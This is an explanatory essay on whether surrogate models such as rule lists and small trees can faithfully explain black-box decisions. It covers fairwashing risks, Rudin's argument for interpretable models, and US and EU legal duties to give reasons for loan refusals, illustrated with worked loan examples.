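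In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 800 are from a majority group and 200 are from a minority. The black box approves 400 of the majority (50%) and 60 of the minority (30%). A laundered copy makes the same decisions, except that it approves 40 more people from the minority.

| | Fidelity | Majority approved | Minority approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
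| Honest copy | 98% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Laundered copy | 96% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The honest copy here makes 20 mistakes that cancel out within each group. If both copies have the same number of rules, LaundryML selects the honest one when $\beta = 0.05$, because its total is lower, at 0.029 against 0.038 for the laundered copy. When $\beta = 0.2$, it selects the laundered copy, whose total is 0.032 against 0.056 for the honest one. Anyone shown only the laundered rule list would see 96% fidelity and no gap.

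Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on census income records and on Florida offender records that ProPublica had collected. They report that they found rule lists that were considerably less unfair than the black boxes but still matched them closely.

In the loan example, a copy with 96% fidelity can differ from the black box on 40 people. If all 40 belong to the minority, the minority's approval rate can move by 20 points in either direction, so the copy can show a gap anywhere from 0 to 40 points. At 99% fidelity, the range is 15 to 25 points. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring that risk by this kind of range, calculated over the copies that reach a given fidelity. An auditor who finds a wide range knows that the copy's apparent fairness depends heavily on who chose it.

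Fairwashing can also affect the explanation of a single decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have done the same. The applicant has no reason to suspect discrimination and may never contest the decision.

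### Why equal fidelity allows different reasons

The laundered loan copy changes some of the black box's decisions, so an auditor who has the originals can calculate the 20-point gap directly. The law students' copies are harder to expose because they make nearly the same decisions as the black box but give different reasons for them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a copy can give a false account even with perfect fidelity. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. The black box outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the copy outputs "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. Their outputs match on every case, but if the black box shouldn't use $x_2$, the copy doesn't show that it does.

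Real features rarely match perfectly, but they don't have to. Suppose a black box uses both race and other features, and race decides the answer for a share $q$ of people. For everyone else, the other features settle it. A copy replaces race with postcode, which indicates the wrong race for a share $r$ of people. If these two things are independent, the copy disagrees with the black box on a share

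$$q \times r$$

of people. With $q = 20\%$ and $r = 5\%$, this is 1%. The copy has a fidelity of 99% and never mentions race, although race decides one case in five. Even if postcode is wrong for 20% of people, fidelity is still 96%.

A copy that ignores race can also have high fidelity for an innocent reason. If race decides the black box's answer for only 1% of people, the copy will still agree with it on at least 99%. The fidelity score alone isn't enough to tell this case from the previous one.

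The disagreements are more informative than the fidelity score. In the first example, they all fall among the 500 people, out of 10,000, whose postcode doesn't match their race. The copy is wrong about 100 of them, so its fidelity is 80% for this group and 100% for everyone else. An auditor who suspects postcode is standing in for race should start with these people, which requires only existing records. If postcode and race always match, there are no such people to examine.

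For COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues found that each type of model predicted the remaining score almost as well without race as with it. They also cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race. Reporting both extremes is more honest than reporting one surrogate, because it shows how much remains uncertain given the data.

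### When altered inputs can settle the question

An auditor who can query the black box can create cases missing from the data. In the postcode example, changing a person's race but not their postcode will change the black box's answer for about 20% of people, assuming race has two values. The copy predicts no changes, so a few hundred queries would be enough to show that its account is false.

Changing a feature to test its effect works only if the black box takes that feature as an input. Changing a COMPAS defendant's recorded race would not change the score, because the questionnaire doesn't ask for race. Scores could still differ between racial groups if their answers about work or education differ. Detecting that requires comparing real people from each group.

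Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature that matters. If either of two features is enough to trigger a refusal, an applicant who has both will still be refused after one is removed. This is probably why altering the three bytes in Trustee's tree had no effect on the VPN detector. The auditor has to change such features together, which requires some idea of which features can each trigger the same result.

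The altered cases also need to be possible. A 20-year-old can't have been first arrested at 30, for example, so the black box's score for that case would reveal little about how it scores real defendants.

A dishonest company could also detect unusual queries and answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. To guard against this, an auditor can make the test queries resemble ordinary applications and resubmit some real past cases to see whether the answers match the recorded decisions.

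An auditor who can see only the surrogate can't run any of these tests. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that fairwashed copies still worked for people outside the group they were built to explain and could transfer from one black box to another. An auditor therefore can't expect to expose a fairwashed copy just by trying it on new people, and the researchers conclude that detection will be difficult in practice.

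## Whether a surrogate can explain a high-stakes decision

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped estimate how COMPAS uses age, argues that surrogates are the wrong tool for decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). Her argument applies even to a surrogate built in good faith from a model that anyone can query. Such a surrogate avoids the problems in the earlier examples, where researchers designed copies that misled the law students and missing data weakened the COMPAS surrogates.

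### Rudin's argument

Her case against surrogates rests on three premises:

1. If a surrogate always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the surrogate instead.
2. If a surrogate sometimes differs from the black box, it gives some people a wrong account of their decision.
3. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, such as age or income, a readable model can often predict as well as a black box.

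She concludes that organisations should try to build a readable model from the start.

A surrogate that matches the original model perfectly may still be too large to read. A decision tree that exactly copies even a small forest can have hundreds of leaves. Someone who has a perfect copy may also have no power to put it to use; for example, an auditor who reconstructs a lender's secret formula can't make the lender switch to it.

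To illustrate how explanations can be wrong, Rudin describes a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and so is wrong for one person in ten. She argues that if people can't know whether an explanation is correct, they can't trust either model. But anyone with access to the black box can run both models on the same person and see whether they agree. Rudin's other objection is harder to answer. A surrogate can match the black box's output while using completely different features, as the law students' copies did.

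Her evidence that readable models can be accurate comes mostly from her own field of work. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes, and she reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes on those data. For reoffending, she gives a list of three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for:

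- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On the Broward County data, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

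Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available, to explain why accurate readable models might be common. If many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience. It doesn't guarantee that a particular dataset has a simple model in its Rashomon set.

The premise that interpretable models can match black-box accuracy is weaker for images. In the Route, Interpret, Repeat experiments, a single interpretable model scored well below the original network on one dataset of skin-lesion images. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can see which parts such a network compares but can't follow how it computes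 their similarity, so it is less interpretable than a short rule list.

### Her position in August 2026

Rudin still held her view on high-stakes decisions when Scallan interviewed her for *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). She said that data on loans, crime and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complicated models, and that she and her collaborators now have mathematical results showing that, when data are noisy, simple models perform as well as complicated ones under very general conditions.

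An example shows how noise reduces the benefit of complexity. Suppose a complex credit model identifies the underlying pattern correctly for 92% of borrowers and a simple one for 90%. Unpredictable events, such as illness or an inheritance, then reverse the outcome for 30% of borrowers at random. The complex model's accuracy becomes

$$0.92 \times 0.7 + 0.08 \times 0.3 = 66.8\%,$$

and the simple model's becomes 66.0%. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.8, and a lender would need about six times as many test cases to detect it. The complex model is still better, though, by eight borrowers in every thousand. A lender with millions of customers might care about that, so noise alone doesn't settle the choice in this example.

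Rudin considers black boxes generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when a program outlines organs in medical images. She also said that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Her argument is therefore little help to an organisation that uses a language model for a task no simple model can do.

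### Surrogates as idealisations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends surrogates by comparing them with scientific models. He accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. But he argues that it can still provide real understanding, because successful scientific models also misrepresent what they describe.

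One of his examples concerns vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a model from game theory in which sharing benefits each bat in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the benefit of sharing.

Fleisher argues that LIME, the local method that fits a linear model around one case, works similarly. The linear model is simple enough to understand, leaves out features that make no important difference, and focuses on small changes an applicant might be able to make. A small surrogate tree also simplifies and leaves things out, so the comparison extends to global surrogates. Fleisher concludes only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle, and he concedes that many current uses may be poorly supported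 because different methods often disagree about which features matter.

Some simplifications do harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but it allowed nitrogen from farms to travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

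Sullivan therefore asks what would show that a surrogate has distorted only things that don't matter, and considers three possible rules:

- The surrogate and the black box give the same output for every input.
- If someone removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, the black box still makes the same decision.
- One of these rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold.

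Sullivan argues that matching outputs is not enough, because it doesn't test whether the surrogate has picked out the right features. Removing the supposedly irrelevant features does test this, one decision at a time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test, though Ghosh and colleagues came close when they rebuilt an image's embedding from ten concepts and passed it through the original network. For a loan model, removing a feature would in practice mean replacing it with other realistic values, so the test depends on choosing those values well.

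According to Sullivan, a rule that holds only with high probability may be good enough for finding faults in a model, but people affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one. Fleisher agrees, writing that if a lender tells a loan applicant her income was too low, this had better be what drove the decision. That requirement still applies when the surrogate is described as an idealisation.

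Another important difference between a surrogate and a good scientific model is how much users know about where each one fails. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure, so they know when to use something else. A surrogate's users usually get only a single fidelity score. Publishing the regions where the surrogate and the network disagree, perhaps as rules like those of Haldar and colleagues, would bring users closer to what physicists know about the gas law.

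### Using a surrogate to find faults

A surrogate that explains a model only partially can still help an auditor discover that something is wrong with it. The auditor can use the surrogate to form a hypothesis and then test it on the black box, as Jacobs and colleagues did with Kitsune. If the hypothesis is wrong, the auditor loses some time, but nobody receives a false explanation.

Rudin objects that a surrogate gives the auditor two models to troubleshoot. The 655 reports by Astra that failed their check are evidence of this extra work, but it's reasonable when the black box is already in use and the auditor can't replace it. Rudin also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. An auditor could adopt those names without changing how they work, so this use of surrogates is largely compatible with her argument.

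### Does imitation produce a better small model?

Even if readable models should make high-stakes decisions, the best way to build one might be to train a network and then copy it. A comment on the blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* suggests this, describing extraction as "a neat way of training decision trees". The commenter reasons that training works well on networks, so a network could be a useful intermediate step.

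Among decision trees with at most ten leaves, one predicts the true outcomes best, and no tree of that size trained to copy a network can beat it. Copying can therefore produce a more accurate tree than direct training only if direct training misses the best one because it has too few examples or a poor search method, both of which are common. Copying can help in these cases because the network can label unlimited artificial inputs, and its answers may be less noisy than the recorded outcomes.

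In the 1995 results, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees trained on the true labels. This may be partly because TREPAN could combine several conditions in one split and the other method could not. A fair test has to compare models of the same type and size.

Imitation compares less favourably with directly training the same type of model. Eshbaugh's linear copy of an insurance-cost network predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the costs. In Vos and Verwer's tests of small tree policies, direct search matched or beat imitation on all but two tasks. One of those two was the largest task, which fits the idea that imitation helps when direct search is too difficult.

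Neither comparison involves trees that decide on loans, but a lender could easily run one that does. It would train two trees of the same size with the same algorithm on the same borrowers, one on repayment records and the other on the network's outputs, and then check both against later repayments. If the tree trained on the network's outputs predicted repayment better, the lender would have a good reason to use it in place of the network. That result would support Rudin's preference for readable models, but it would not show that the tree explains the network's decisions.

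### Behaviour and mechanism

A surrogate describes which outputs go with which inputs, but some critics object that this doesn't explain how the black box produces those outputs. Babic and colleagues (2021), whom Fleisher quotes, put this most harshly. They call the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold", since the reasons given are not necessarily the actual reasons behind the predictions, and describe the result as "ersatz understanding". Neither their objection nor Rudin's depends on studying the inside of a network.

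*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* comes from people interested in network internals, and its wording is milder. According to the post, someone who reads a surrogate tree gets a rough idea of why the network made a decision but still has to make "an approximate inference" instead of following the network's own procedure. The post contrasts surrogates with attempts to extract the algorithm a network is running, and predicts that extraction will be very hard in general. In the comments, a reader asks what happens if something goes wrong on one of the 10 to 15% of inputs where the tree and the network disagree, and the author replies that he has no good answer on hand.

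The post also discusses a compromise by Mike Wu and colleagues, who make the network easier to copy by penalising it according to the average number of questions a decision tree needs to imitate it. That number doesn't change smoothly as the network's weights change, so they train a second network to estimate the penalty. The resulting networks were about as accurate as leading methods, but training took nearly twice as long. The tree still only approximates the finished network.

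Whether this objection matters for a loan depends on what the applicant wants to know. She may want to know which facts about her led to the refusal, which a lender can investigate by changing those facts and querying the network again. She is unlikely to need to know what each layer computes. The blog post discusses a different risk, that an AI system is following a harmful policy nobody has noticed. A surrogate built from ordinary inputs is poor protection against that, because the harmful behaviour might appear only on unusual inputs.

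### What US law requires after a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explains how this applies to black-box models. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, or tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the one the lender used.

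The circular's first endnote covers surrogates and similar methods. It says that some lenders use explanations produced after the decision, which only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models", and they cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance. According to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) does not question the content of any of the documents.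 NCLC (2025) also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

The endnote on validation has therefore lost its official status. But withdrawing the guidance didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the requirement to describe the factors actually scored comes from the regulation's official interpretation, not from the circular. A lender that copies a reason from an inaccurate surrogate still risks giving an inaccurate one.

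A lender has to name the principal factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to describe how or why they counted against the applicant. If someone is refused a loan because of the age of her car, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying the loan.

### What EU law requires

Rudin wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because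 she had to be able to understand the explanation.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can find this out by querying the black box directly. An answer taken from a surrogate describes the surrogate's procedure, which may not be the one the lender applied. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

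This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the decision using the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the 2024 text of the Act, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but the timetable may have changed since.

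None of these rules requires lenders to use readable models. Rudin proposed a law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggested a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender trains a network and a small surrogate tree, then compares them on 1,000 applicants.

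| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tree approves | 790 | 40 |
| Tree refuses | 10 | 160 |

The tree's fidelity is 95% across all applicants but only 80% among those the network refuses (160 of 200). The lower figure matters more here because only refused applicants are entitled to reasons for the decision.

One of the other 40 spends 28% of her income on debt, has missed no payments, and has been in her job for 14 months. The network gives her a score of 0.46 and rejects her, since it approves only scores of at least 0.50. The tree would have approved her, because it approves anyone who spends no more than 30% of their income on debt and has missed no payments.

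If the network makes the decision, she is refused, and the tree contains no reason for the refusal. The lender can look for one by changing her record and querying the network again. Changing her time in the job to 24 months raises her score to 0.53, which is an approval. This supports giving her short time in the job as a reason, though that feature doesn't appear in the tree. Lowering her debt payments to 20% of her income raises the score only to 0.48, which is still a refusal, so the test doesn't support telling her that her debts are too high, even though the nearest refusal rule in the tree would give that reason. The lender would have to test her other details too, because it may not leave out a principal reason.

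The disagreement at least shows the lender that it shouldn't rely on the tree in her case. The lender gets no such signal for the 160 applicants whom both models refuse. The tree might refuse one of them because of missed payments while the network refuses him because of his time in the job. The lender therefore has to check the tree's reasons against the network, and once it has done so for every refused applicant, the tree adds little to the refusal letters.

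If the tree makes the decision, the woman gets her loan, so the lender has no refusal to explain to her. But the tree refuses the ten people whom the network would have approved. One of them spends 31% of his income on debt. The lender can truthfully tell him that it refused him because this is above its 30% limit, since the network played no part in the decision.

He can still argue that a limit of 30% is unfair or badly chosen, and the lender can't answer him by showing that the tree matches the network. The lender needs to know how well the tree predicts repayment. The lender's records may not show this for people like the woman who had been in her job only a short time, because if the network has been making the decisions, nobody like her has received a loan. The lender would have to approve some applicants like her and see whether they repay.
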